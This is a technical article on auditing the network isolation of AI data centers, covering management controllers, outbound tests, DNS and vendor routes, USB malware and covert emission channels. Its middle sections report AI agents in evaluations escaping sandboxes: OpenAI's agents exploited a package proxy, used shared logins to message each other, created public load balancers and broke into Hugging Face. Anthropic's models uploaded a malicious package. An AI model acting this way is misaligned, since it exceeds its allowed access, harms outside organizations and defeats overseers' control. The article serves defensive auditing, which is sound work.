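Each controller needs a unique password that the operator has set to replace the factory one. Moore identified 694 HPE controllers, in use at 84 organizations, that still had their factory passwords. Only six were on the internet, so an external scan would have missed nearly all of them. At least 269 ran the last firmware HPE released for their model, so current firmware doesn't show that anyone changed the password.

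Nearly all of the 694 were the older iLO 4 model. Among iLO 4 controllers whose main administrator account gave out password material, 8.6 percent had the factory password. At that rate, the illustrative cluster would have about 86 controllers with factory passwords. Moore found only one among 4,185 controllers of the next model, but he warns that the true number may be higher because he did not search the full range of that model's possible factory passwords.

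A list of accounts can also miss ways to log in. Moore found that one version of Huawei's controller firmware comes with a default key that gives full administrator rights through a monitoring protocol, and that resetting the account's password leaves the key in place. Auditors should therefore ask for a list of every enabled protocol and try the factory credentials for each.

Firmware versions are easy to collect, but the controller reports its own version, and an intruder who has replaced the firmware can make it report any version. Malware called iLOBleed, which researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, faked firmware upgrades and stayed in place. Auditors can get stronger evidence by reading the controller's firmware chip directly on a sample of servers. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that checks firmware before it runs.

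Even genuine, fully updated firmware may have flaws that its manufacturer hasn't fixed. Moore's team used AI models to help analyze firmware from 40 vendors and confirmed 123 flaws, most of which can be exploited only after logging in. runZero, Moore's company, lists eight affected product families and says the flaws may let an intruder cross between separated networks. One of the eight is OpenBMC, which is open source. Cloudflare chose it because manufacturers' firmware is less transparent and harder to maintain. OpenBMC's code is easier to inspect, but operators who switch to it still have to prevent unauthorized people from reaching the controllers.

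#### How administrators connect

Finally, the auditors trace how people and programs reach the controllers. They can start by using the controllers' login records to list every address that connected in the past 90 days. If 998 controllers have logins only from the management station and two have logins from an office laptop, the laptop is part of the boundary. The auditors then check how people reach the management station, and trace each path back until it ends at a keyboard inside the protected area or at an outside network.

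Monitoring systems belong on the list because they often hold passwords for every controller. Remotely controlled power strips and the switches that let one keyboard and screen operate many servers also belong on it. Moore found 875 of these power strips and 707 of these switches exposed on the internet.

The records cover only the events that were logged. Cloudflare, which runs servers in more than 270 cities, logs authorization, power changes and firmware updates on its controllers. After learning of a vulnerability, it used these logs to check for malicious activity. An operator without such logs will have to rely on interviews and cable inspections.

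### Would removing remote management be safer?

Large AI data centers have hardware failures every day, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed server can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks. Operators therefore have reason to keep controllers connected, even though disconnecting them and sending technicians to the racks would close most of the routes described above.

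The strength of this reply depends on the size of the cluster. Suppose five out of 1,000 servers each day need a restart or repair that an administrator could have done remotely, and two people spend half an hour on each. That takes five person-hours a day, which most operators could staff. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 servers would need 500 person-hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A training job also doesn't have to wait for the technician if there are spare servers and the software can restart the failed work on them, as Guo and Tomlinson recommend.

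Updates are a bigger problem. If installing firmware by hand takes two people 15 minutes per server, updating every server once takes 500 person-hours even in the smaller cluster. An operator might then put off security fixes, and the extra visits would bring more people and equipment into the machine room. The operator would also lose the remote temperature and power readings that warn of failures.

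Management controllers keep running after their cables are disconnected, and a compromised server could still use the internal channel to alter its own controller. On models that switch ports automatically, unplugging the management cable could move the controller to the front-end network, which is worse than leaving the cable connected. Before disconnecting the cables, an operator has to set the port mode to dedicated and close the internal channel.

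Disconnecting the management controllers is probably worth the labor for a small group of servers that hold the most valuable model weights. Larger clusters need remote management, but administrators can do it from a room in the same building. The operator can give the management network its own switches, with no link to the office or the internet, and put the administrators' consoles inside the protected area. Administrators could still restart a server without walking to the rack, but an outsider would first have to get into the building or into a machine already connected to that network.

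## Testing connections that start inside the cluster

A cluster that blocks every connection from the internet can still receive commands from an outsider, because firewalls let in replies to connections that start inside. For example, a program on one server can open a web connection to an outside machine, run the command in the reply, and send the result with its next request.

Security engineers call these regular check-ins beaconing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They left a program on its servers that fetched new commands every five seconds, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. At that rate, each server would send 17,280 requests a day, which a defender watching outbound traffic could notice. A program that checked in once a day would be far harder to spot, and the outsider would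 only have to wait up to a day for it to fetch new commands.

### The usual approved exceptions

Few operators block all outbound traffic, because servers need updates and correct clocks, and staff need to know when something breaks. The table lists the exceptions auditors can expect to find.

| Exception | What the cluster uses it for | Where the traffic can end up | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
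| Software package mirror | Installing and updating programs | Public package registries | Whether the mirror can contact anything else, and whether servers can upload to it |
| Name lookup | Turning names into network addresses | Any server that answers for a name | Whether the cluster needs outside names at all |
| Time | Keeping clocks in agreement | Public time servers | Whether a clock in the building could replace them |
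| Licensing | Proving that the operator has paid for software | The software company | Whether the license works offline |
| Monitoring | Sending logs and alerts to staff | A monitoring company's cloud | What the logs contain, and whether the company can send commands back |
| Data transfer | Bringing in training data and sending out results | Partners and cloud storage | Limits on size and direction |
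| Vendor support | Fault reports and remote repairs | The vendor's offices and contractors | Who can start a session, and when |

A server with no internet access may still be able to exchange data with an outsider through name lookups. The server sends a lookup to the cluster's name server. If the name server doesn't have the answer, it forwards the lookup to the outside server responsible for that name, which an outsider may run. The lookup carries a little text out, and the reply carries a little back. At 100 bytes per lookup and 100 lookups a second, a terabyte of model weights would take more than three years to leave, but a short command could arrive in less than a second. An operator can close this route by having the name server resolve only the names of machines inside the cluster.

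Vendor support links deserve a close look because they exist to let an outsider in. A storage system may open a connection to its manufacturer to report a fault, and the manufacturer's engineer may then use the same connection to log in. Anyone who takes over a computer in the support office could do the same. Fault reports can also include copies of a machine's memory, with whatever data it was processing. The safest arrangement is to leave the link unplugged until a repair needs it, and have an employee watch the session. Auditors can then compare the firewall's records with the repair tickets and ask for an explanation of any session that has no ticket.

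Exceptions often stay in place after the need for them has ended. *SC-7 Boundary Protection*, part of NIST's catalog of security controls (SP 800-53), tells organizations to record why they need each exception and for how long, and to remove those they no longer need. If the operator's list has no end dates, auditors can ask the owner of each exception what would stop working without it, though sometimes nobody knows who the owner is.

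### Running an outbound test

The list says what should be able to leave. To learn what can leave, auditors try it:

1. Set up a server on the internet that accepts connections on every port number and records whatever arrives. Register a domain name for it, so that name lookups leave a record too.
2. Try the server from an ordinary office connection. If it misses those attempts, silence from the cluster will mean nothing.
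3. Choose machines in the computing, data storage, access and management zones. Send from every network that each machine touches, over both IPv4 and IPv6.
4. Attempt every TCP port number, the common UDP services such as name lookup and time, and the echo messages that engineers use to check a link. Repeat the web requests through any proxy that the machines normally use.
5. Put a unique code in each attempt where the protocol allows it. Address translation can make 1,000 servers look like one, and the code shows which of them sent the traffic.
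6. Record the traffic on the outer side of every known boundary device while the test runs.
7. Compare the results with the list of approved exceptions.

The three sets of records can disagree, and the disagreements are informative.

| At the boundary | At the auditors' server | At the sending machine | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | No reply | A filter inside blocked the attempt, or the machine never sent it |
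| Recorded | Nothing | No reply | The traffic left the cluster and something farther out stopped it |
| Recorded | Arrived | No reply | Data can leave, although an ordinary connection can't open |
| Recorded | Arrived | Reply | A two-way route works |
| Either | Nothing | Reply | A device in between answered for the server and may have its own connections |
| Nothing | Arrived | Either | A route bypasses every boundary device on the auditors' list |

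The last result would be the most alarming, since it points to a modem or cable that the inventory missed.

Auditors have little reason to test only a sample of servers, because the operator can run the test as a job on all of them. If each of the illustrative cluster's 1,000 servers made 10 attempts a second, each would try every TCP port number in under two hours. A sample could easily miss a single server for which an engineer once opened the firewall.

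Like an external scan, the test misses rules that apply to only one outside party, such as a rule that lets a storage system contact only its manufacturer. Auditors have to look for such rules in the firewall's configuration. They should also record ordinary outbound traffic for at least a month, since a license check may happen only once a month.

#### Exfiltration tests

NIST's catalog also has a control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, that calls for organizations to prevent exfiltration (the unauthorized removal of data) and to test for it at intervals they set. The accompanying guidance suggests monitoring for beaconing and comparing the volume and type of traffic with what the operator expects.

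Gouvernement du Québec's *SC-07(10) Prévention de l'exfiltration* (2026) calls for an exfiltration test every year or after any significant change. A UK defence standard, which myctrl.tools also reproduces, requires suppliers to test both authorized and covert channels at least every 12 months.

Authorized channels are worth testing because a thief would probably prefer them. Auditors can send a file of random numbers through the data transfer node and see whether anyone asks about it. If nobody asks about a 10-gigabyte file, a thief might be able to take a terabyte in 100 pieces of that size.

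#### An open path at Anthropic's testing partner

Even a single web request from inside the cluster can be a useful test. In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which its models had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on, so the models didn't have to defeat any barrier. Anthropic writes that carefully validating all internet paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem.

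Irregular, the company that built the evaluations, confirms in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available". A later review by Anthropic found a fourth incident in another of Irregular's evaluations. It happened in January but wasn't discovered until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*. An outbound test could have found the open path before the first run, while reading transcripts can reveal one only after a model has used it.

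According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now wants its staff and outside evaluators to verify isolation before every cybersecurity evaluation, and it has set its own clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

### Services with their own internet access

Suppose a cluster's firewall lets its servers contact only a package mirror, and the mirror can contact the internet. An outbound test would show that every direct connection from a server to the internet is blocked. But the mirror fetches files from the internet at the servers' request, so only its software separates the servers from the internet. If a loose setting or a flaw lets a server make the mirror fetch something other than packages, the server gains the mirror's internet access.

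Auditors therefore have to examine each exception as a separate system. They repeat the outbound test from the mirror, then find out which requests it accepts from the servers, who can change its settings and which other systems it can reach. A monitoring collector may pass its logs to a second collector in the office, which sends them to a cloud service. Auditors follow each path until it reaches the internet or a system with no connections out of the cluster. If seven exceptions each depend on four other systems, auditors have up to 35 systems to examine. Reachability tools can compute these paths, but only after someone has entered the permissions.

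A mirror that staff fill by hand from checked media has no live connection to the internet, so programs in the cluster cannot reach the internet through it. If the mirror must download on request, *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), from GitLab, which sells software-development tools, recommends limiting it to the registries it serves and blocking administrative functions that ordinary users never need. GitLab also advises operators to treat any internal service that untrusted programs can reach as if it faced the internet.

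Even if a mirror can connect only to public registries, an intruder who controls it might be able to send data out through them, because strangers can publish on these registries. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model that had direct internet access, rather than a mirror, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

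### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The proxy that OpenAI's agents used as a relay in May 2026 was a package service of this kind. It was in the research environment where the company tested its models, which ran each model's actions in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The public account of this case is the most detailed one of how an AI company's outbound controls failed, although the environment was not an air-gapped cluster.

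The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit software flaws. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the setting a "highly isolated environment" whose only network access was for installing packages through an internally hosted service. This service was JFrog's Artifactory, according to the technical report. OpenAI meant its controls to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and connections to prohibited destinations. However, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Artifactory itself had internet access so that it could download packages. In an account quoted on Willison's blog, Hugging Face described Artifactory as a "primary permitted network egress", meaning an approved way out.

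The models got past the boundary through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. The technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents first reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices disallowed internet access. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detects scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run. |
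| July 5 | After an outage, responders discover that agents have administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline. |
| July 6 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt Artifactory online. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it fail. |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
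| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity involving Artifactory, and staff begin stopping the evaluation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |

Hugging Face recognized the intrusion before OpenAI did, although OpenAI's staff had been the first to see the open route. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack eight weeks after the first internet access. The July 19 alert was about activity in OpenAI's own systems, and investigators linked that activity to the attack only after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

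The earlier warnings did not reach the right people or did not persuade them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff judged on June 27 that the evaluation could continue. The leaders who handled the July 5 response did not understand how significant the agents' actions were. OpenAI now says some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

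The failed attempts on July 6 show that one retest after a repair isn't enough to confirm that a route is closed. An auditor who sent the agents' three requests at the same time would also have seen them fail and might have reported the route closed, but agents got through about 35 hours later. A yearly test would have done no better, because it would have had only about a 15 percent chance of falling between May 26 and July 20.

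#### What OpenAI changed

On July 20 OpenAI began cutting off the sandboxes' outbound traffic, and it later removed Artifactory from the environment. Its new rules bar high-risk workloads from accessing the internet directly or through another system ("transitive" access). Two independent layers enforce this restriction, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

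High-risk workloads may still use a service that supplies cached internet content, and other workloads may get approval to use it for live pages. An auditor would have to examine that service as closely as Artifactory.

OpenAI also added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. On July 19, agents had obtained credentials for its cloud account and used them to create public load balancers, which pass incoming internet traffic to servers. This may have exposed some internal systems to inbound connections. Outbound access can lead to inbound access within hours, so auditors should check which machines and accounts can change the boundary.

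OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to check the isolation regularly, and is adding automated probes to test whether the controls work. It plans to move toward having AI agents attack its defenses continuously. The technical report gives no schedule or pass mark for these tests, so outsiders can't yet compare them with a yearly SC-7(10) test.

### A configuration error or an unknown flaw

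People disagree about whether a competent audit would have prevented the incident. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, blamed the design, telling the technology news site The Stack that the sandboxes didn't need a caching proxy. He said people or agents outside could have placed the packages in a read-only location, and OpenAI could have put a data diode around the environment. The technical report, published a month later, describes alerts on June 27 and July 5, contrary to his suspicion that nobody was monitoring the environment.

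OpenAI and JFrog emphasize the flaws. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes "a genuine zero-day unknown to the world". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has had no chance to fix. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but doesn't describe the tests. The argument is that no check of routes could have found flaws that nobody knew about.

The technical report supports part of this argument. On July 9 an agent tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. An auditor making the same attempt would have correctly recorded a block but missed the flaws the agents found. A scanner that looks for known flaws would have missed them too. Fixing one flaw wasn't enough, since the agents found another after OpenAI rebuilt the service.

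But even without knowing about any flaw, an auditor could have seen that the sandboxes could reach Artifactory and that Artifactory could reach the internet. OpenAI had set up both connections on purpose. The agents used Artifactory to contact a public bug-tracking site and other sites, so its internet access wasn't limited to package registries. An outbound test from Artifactory would probably have revealed this in May.

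Some of the agents' other activity didn't depend on a flaw. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same Artifactory login, and the agents used it to leave messages for each other, although most were supposed to work in isolation. An auditor could have found this shared access by logging in from one sandbox, saving a file and looking for it from another. In a separate workload, agents used WebCache, an approved service for reading web content, to write files to Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion, and doesn't say whether WebCache was meant to allow uploads. Auditors could have tested whether it did by trying to send a harmless file through it to their own server.

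So the design reading is right about the route, and OpenAI and JFrog are right about the flaws. An audit that followed each permitted service outward would have found that the sandboxes' isolation depended on Artifactory having no serious flaw. That finding might not have changed anything, because OpenAI already knew Artifactory was online, and many operators would have accepted the risk for easy package installation.

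Standard severity ratings could have encouraged them to accept it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65924* (2026), a Spanish government record of one Artifactory flaw, rates it 6.5 out of 10, or medium. The flaw could let users of the service reach outside addresses, without an account if the operator allowed anonymous use. The record doesn't mention the incident. A medium rating seems reasonable for an ordinary office network, where everyone can already browse the web, but where the service is the only barrier to the internet, the same flaw removes the isolation.

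A more aggressive test might have found one of the flaws. JFrog puts the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU-hours, far beyond any ordinary security test, but GitLab writes that the agents compromised the proxy within roughly the first half hour of the sandbox test. The first figure measures total chip time and the second measures elapsed time, and some of the agents came from a model that had trained while the earlier route was open. Still, the figures suggest that auditors with similar models could have found a way through. Anthropic now asks evaluators to have the model try to escape before they evaluate it, ideally inside a second sandbox and without internet access. If the model fails, evaluators learn only that it found no way out in the time they allowed.

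Little evidence about the boundary comes from outside OpenAI. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers how the agents behaved but not how OpenAI had configured its network. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked for an analysis of only July 7 to 13, which excludes the first internet access in May.

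The argument about unknown flaws is also much weaker after late May, because OpenAI's own staff had seen the disallowed access by then. An auditor could have asked them and learned that the boundary was open. Before sending any test traffic, auditors should read the security alerts and incident tickets since the last audit, including those closed as harmless.

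## Why a clean audit does not prove isolation

Suppose the auditors have finished and everything looks right. The inventory matches the purchase records, the computed routes all stop at the boundary, and the scans and outbound tests got through only on approved routes. It is now easy to confuse three claims:

- "We found no unapproved route" describes the search. The auditors' records can prove it.
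- "No unapproved route exists" describes the network on the day of the audit. It is an inference from the search.
- "No unapproved route will appear" is a forecast about a network that people will keep changing after the auditors leave.

A clean audit means that the auditors found no route from the internet to the cluster. An operator who announces that the audit "confirmed" the cluster's isolation is claiming that no route exists, which the audit does not prove. A customer who relies on that announcement six months later is also assuming that no route has opened since.

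### What a clean result is worth

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a cluster has an unapproved route, and an audit finds such a route 80 percent of the time if there is one. Both figures are illustrative. Out of 1,000 clusters like this, 300 have a route. The audit finds 240 of those and misses 60. If there are no false alarms, the 700 clusters without a route also pass, so 60 of the 760 clean results are wrong:

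(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 7.9%

If a second test is equally good and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, it would find 48 of the remaining 60. That leaves 12 wrong results among 712, or 1.7 percent. In practice, two tests of the same network often miss the same things.

| What the two tests have in common | Chance of a route after two clean results |
|---|---|
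| Nothing | 1.7% |
| Both are poor at finding hidden routes | 3.5% |
| An inventory that omits some devices | 4.5% |
| Everything (the same test, repeated) | 7.9% |

For the inventory row, suppose there are 100 routes, 10 of which run through devices missing from the list, and each test finds 80 of the other 90. The second test will probably find most of the listed routes the first missed, but it can't find the 10 unlisted ones. Both tests miss about 11 of the 100 routes, compared with 4 if their misses were unrelated. More tests barely help if they all use the same inventory, because the chance that a route remains can't fall below 4.1 percent.

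Two tests can also miss the same routes even if they rely on different records. Suppose two-thirds of routes are accidental and one-third are deliberately hidden, and each test finds 95 percent of the accidental routes but only half of the hidden ones. Each test still finds 80 percent of routes overall, and one clean result leaves a 7.9 percent chance that a route exists. But five-sixths of the routes the first test misses are hidden, and the second test finds only half of hidden routes.

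An auditor who has already run a port scan and has time for only one more test would probably learn more from the carriers' invoices than from a second scan.

The 80 percent figure also depends on who opened the route. An audit might find only 20 percent of the routes that a capable attacker has hidden. In that case, a clean result would lower the chance that such a route exists only from 30 percent to 26 percent.

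### Control networks that were never separate

The starting figure of 30 percent matters as much as the quality of the test. Some evidence for what that figure should be comes from industrial control networks, which run facilities such as power plants.

On May 25, 2011, Sean McGurk of the US Department of Homeland Security told a US House subcommittee that "in no case have we ever found the operations network" separated from the company's business network. His department saw an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

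McGurk based this on hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies. Companies chose whether to take part, so the sample could overrepresent careful firms or firms that already had problems. In his spoken testimony he didn't define a connection or say how many of the companies had believed their networks were separate. A few companies with 250 connections would raise the average, so a typical company may have had fewer than 11. The connections led to business networks rather than directly to the internet, although office computers usually have internet access.

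The testimony is 15 years old, and McGurk said many of the systems involved were 10, 20 or 30 years old, whereas the operator of a new AI cluster can plan the separation from the start. Still, hundreds of assessments that found no separated networks are hard to dismiss. If an auditor of those control networks started from a 95 percent chance of a connection and ran the test that finds 80 percent of connections, a clean result would lower that chance only to 79 percent.

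Stricter rules don't eliminate the problem either, judging by the estimate RAND heard of about 300 unintended contacts a year on classified networks. Neither source gives a rate for AI clusters, so an auditor should show how the conclusion changes with the starting figure:

| Chance of a route before the audit | After one clean test | After two unrelated clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
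| 30% | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 23% | 5.7% |
| 95% | 79% | 43% |

### How quickly the result goes out of date

Now suppose that no route existed on the day of the audit. Engineers make 200 network changes a day, counting firewall edits, new cables and replaced machines, and one change in 20,000 accidentally opens a route. These figures are illustrative too. In 90 days the engineers make 18,000 changes, and the chance that at least one of them opens a route is

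1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 59%.

| Days since the audit | Chance that at least one route has opened |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 7 | 7% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 90 | 59% |
| 365 | 97% |

Drift soon outweighs the quality of the original audit. If the chance of a route was 7.9 percent on the first day, the chance that the cluster has had one by day 90 is 63 percent. A second test that cut the starting chance to 1.7 percent would lower the 90-day chance only to 60 percent, so the operator would do better to spend the money on checking again later.

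Real changes are less regular than this. One firmware update can alter 1,000 management controllers at once, so routes may appear rarely but in large batches. A route can also open without any change, when someone discovers a flaw in an approved service, as the agents in OpenAI's research environment did.

An operator can estimate its own rate by dividing the number of routes it finds by the number of changes, but a short clean record doesn't prove much. If a quarter's 18,000 changes opened no routes, and the checks would have caught any that did, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 6,000, more than three times the rate in the example. At one in 6,000, a clean quarter would happen about 5 percent of the time.

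Guo and Tomlinson made their point about audits and snapshots when discussing data regulations, but it also applies to network routes. For data regulations, they propose automatic, real-time logging wherever the data center handles data.

### Checking continuously

If each quarterly audit found and closed every route, the cluster in the example would still have an open route about 34 percent of the time. An equally good daily check would reduce that to 0.5 percent. Even then, a route could stay open for up to a day, and a thief could copy a terabyte in far less time. Continuous checks reduce the chance that an attacker finds an open route, but someone could still use one before it closes.

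Operators can combine several kinds of check:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each device's live settings with the approved ones | Edits that someone made outside the normal process | Mistakes in the approved settings, new modems, and devices that report false settings |
| Repeat the inbound and outbound probes | A route that is open to the tester at that moment | Rules that admit only one outside party, and routes that open between probes |
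| Record traffic at the boundary | Unexpected traffic through a known device | Unused routes, traffic that bypasses the device, and stolen data inside approved transfers |

Comparing live settings with approved ones takes little enough compute to run every few minutes, but it depends on a careful approval process. If an engineer requests a firewall rule that opens a route and a reviewer approves it by mistake, the live and approved settings will match. A reachability analysis of the proposed change would be more likely to reveal the route.

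Among these checks, only traffic records can show whether anyone used a route. Operators should keep them for at least as long as a route might go unnoticed. If an operator takes 90 days to find a route but deletes records after 30, nobody can tell what data left the cluster during the first 60 days.

#### Blind spots inside the accelerator fabric

In an office network, engineers can put a firewall or a traffic recorder between two groups of machines. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, lists "inspection and enforcement points that simply don't exist in accelerator fabrics" as a critical gap in current standards. In these fabrics, the networks that link AI chips, a network card can read and write another machine's memory directly without involving its operating system, so the data may never pass through software on the servers.

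The volume of traffic also makes monitoring difficult. If each of the illustrative cluster's 8,000 fabric ports carried 400 gigabits a second, recording one second of traffic would take 400 terabytes of storage. FAI says monitoring methods that work in ordinary companies may be infeasible at such speeds, and Guo and Tomlinson also expect the scale and speed of AI data centers to make monitoring and real-time detection very difficult.

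The operator can still monitor the edges of the fabric. Data leaving the fabric has to pass through another connection, such as a server's front-end port or a cable from a fabric switch to another network, and those links carry much less traffic. But an intruder could move from server to server inside the fabric without appearing in any record until data reached an edge.

In its analysis of single-owner data centers that train frontier models, FAI found that the most widely used security standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, were not designed for that setting. A certificate under one of them is therefore weak evidence that anyone has examined the fabric.

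#### Planting test routes

A traffic log can be empty because the cluster has no leaks or because the recorder has stopped working. A small team can test the monitoring by opening a harmless route without telling the staff who watch the alerts, then timing how long those staff take to find it.

The team might let one test server contact one outside address, plug an unlisted laptop into a management switch, or turn on a cellular modem in a rack. The machine at the inner end should hold no real data and have no access to other machines. The team should control the outer end and set a timer to close the route if nobody has closed it by then. If the cluster is too sensitive for any connection to the internet, the team can connect the route to a sealed box that imitates an outside server.

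Planting routes lets the operator measure the detection rate instead of assuming it is 80 percent, though the measurement is rough if the team plants only a few. If the staff find 16 out of 20, the estimate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent. If they find all 20, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the rate is above 86 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is above 99 percent would take 299 planted routes with no misses, or almost six years at one a week.

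The measured rate is probably too optimistic, because the team can only plant routes it has thought of. A state's intelligence service may have thought of others. The team can reduce this bias by copying routes from past incidents and by asking outsiders to design some of the tests.

### Removable drives

All these checks look for network connections, but people can also carry data into or out of the cluster. An air gap makes this more common, since staff still have to bring in software updates and training data. If an operator disconnects the package mirror and fills it by hand, this closes a network route, but the cluster's isolation then depends on the drives staff use.

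ESET (2021), a security company, reviewed all 17 sets of malware then publicly known to target air-gapped networks. All of them were built for spying and used USB drives to cross the gap. In most cases the attackers first infected an ordinary computer with internet access, for example by email. Once someone plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware copied itself onto the drive. When that person later used the drive on an isolated computer, the malware ran there, collected files and hid them on the drive. It sent the files to the attackers the next time the drive was plugged into the connected computer.

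About half of the 17 could only carry data out. The rest could also bring commands in, although most accepted only a few simple ones. In rarer cases the attackers used no connected computer and apparently had someone on site to carry the drive.

Attackers have kept using the method. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that targeted isolated systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least 2019. The group also used tools capable of reaching isolated systems against a government organization in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. Park's *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (2026) analyzes a North Korean group's tools that pass commands and stolen data between connected and isolated computers on removable drives. Park's team at the security company Zscaler found the campaign in December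 2025. The analysis doesn't name any isolated network the group entered.

The Japanese army required staff to scan USB drives on receipt and during use, but the rule did not prevent an infection. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026) summarizes a Nikkei report that cited internal army documents. The army received eight USB drives during earthquake relief work in March 2024, and six carried malware. It discovered the infection only in February 2025, after a soldier reported a slow computer. By then, people had connected the infected drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data.

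A port scan at any time during those 11 months could have come back clean. The known cases are also probably an undercount. ESET points out that security companies find new malware through reports from their products, and isolated computers don't send any. Several of the 17 sets had been active for years before anyone exposed them.

All 17 pieces of malware were for Windows, and AI servers mostly run Linux. This gives the servers some protection against the known malware, but it doesn't protect a Windows laptop that an administrator uses to manage them. An attacker who wants model weights could also write a Linux version.

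Someone could steal the weights on a removable drive. A pocket-sized drive can hold several terabytes, which is more than enough, and at one gigabyte a second it takes 17 minutes to copy a terabyte. Auditors can compare the register of approved drives with the serial numbers each computer has logged, and check that every drive that entered is still inside or has a record of its removal or destruction. They can also plug an unregistered drive into a sample of machines to see whether the machines reject it and whether anyone responds to the alert.

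### Maintenance laptops

A technician may plug a laptop into the management network on Monday and use it on the internet at home on Tuesday. The laptop is never on both networks at once, so a reachability analysis on either day would show no route between them. But the laptop could bring malware into the management network on its next visit, and files copied to it on Monday could reach the internet on Tuesday. Even a slow management port could transfer a terabyte during a repair visit of two or three hours.

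If a laptop is connected for only one hour a week, an auditor who checks at a random moment has a 1 in 168 chance of finding it. Switch records that cover every hour of several months are much more useful. Auditors can compare the hardware addresses in them with the visitor log and ask where each laptop is kept between visits, which should be a locked cabinet inside the protected area.

A laptop with a cellular modem, or one that shares a phone's connection, is even more serious because it can be a route from the internet to the management network while it is plugged in. A continuous radio survey might detect the modem, but an outbound test from the servers wouldn't find the route unless the laptop was forwarding traffic at the time.

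### Signals from heat, sound, light and radio

Computers give off heat, noise, light and weak radio waves. A program can vary these emissions to encode data that a nearby receiver can decode. Researchers call this a covert channel. For example, the signal in a video cable changes with the colors on the screen, and the cable radiates some of it like an antenna. A program can therefore control a radio signal without any radio hardware by making tiny changes to the colors.

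*TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 earlier covert channels with a new one of this kind. The table gives some of the paper's rates and distances, along with the time each channel would need to send a 256-bit encryption key or a terabyte of model weights at its full rate with no errors.

| Source of the signal | Highest rate (bits per second) | Distance | Time for a key | Time for a terabyte |
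|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from a processor | 0.002 | 0.4 m | 36 hours | 127 million years |
| Ultrasound from a loudspeaker | 20 | 19.7 m | 13 seconds | 12,700 years |
| Magnetic field of a processor | 40 | 1 m | 6 seconds | 6,300 years |
| Light from an LED | 3,330 | 9 m | under 1 second | 76 years |
| Radio from a video cable (TEMPEST-LoRa) | 21,600 | 87.5 m | under 1 second | 12 years |
| Radio from memory chips | 300,000 | 3 m | under 1 second | 10 months |
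| Radio from a video cable (TrojPix) | 8.1 million | 208 m | under 1 second | 11 days |

An attack doesn't always reach its highest data rate at its longest distance. The Hacker News' *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions* (2026) notes that the researchers measured the two separately for TrojPix. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) likewise reports its longest distance, 87.5 meters, and its highest rate, 21.6 kilobits a second, as separate results. A receiver 200 meters away would probably need much longer than 11 days to collect a terabyte through TrojPix.

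These attacks normally require a malicious program on a machine inside. TrojPix, for instance, sends data out but doesn't give an attacker a way to get in. The program doesn't need administrator rights, but it needs a screen that is switched on and connected by a digital video cable. Servers in racks rarely have a screen, so an intruder would first have to move the weights to an administrator's workstation. The program also stops sending when someone touches the mouse or keyboard, so sending a terabyte from a workstation that is idle for 14 hours a day would take at least 20 days.

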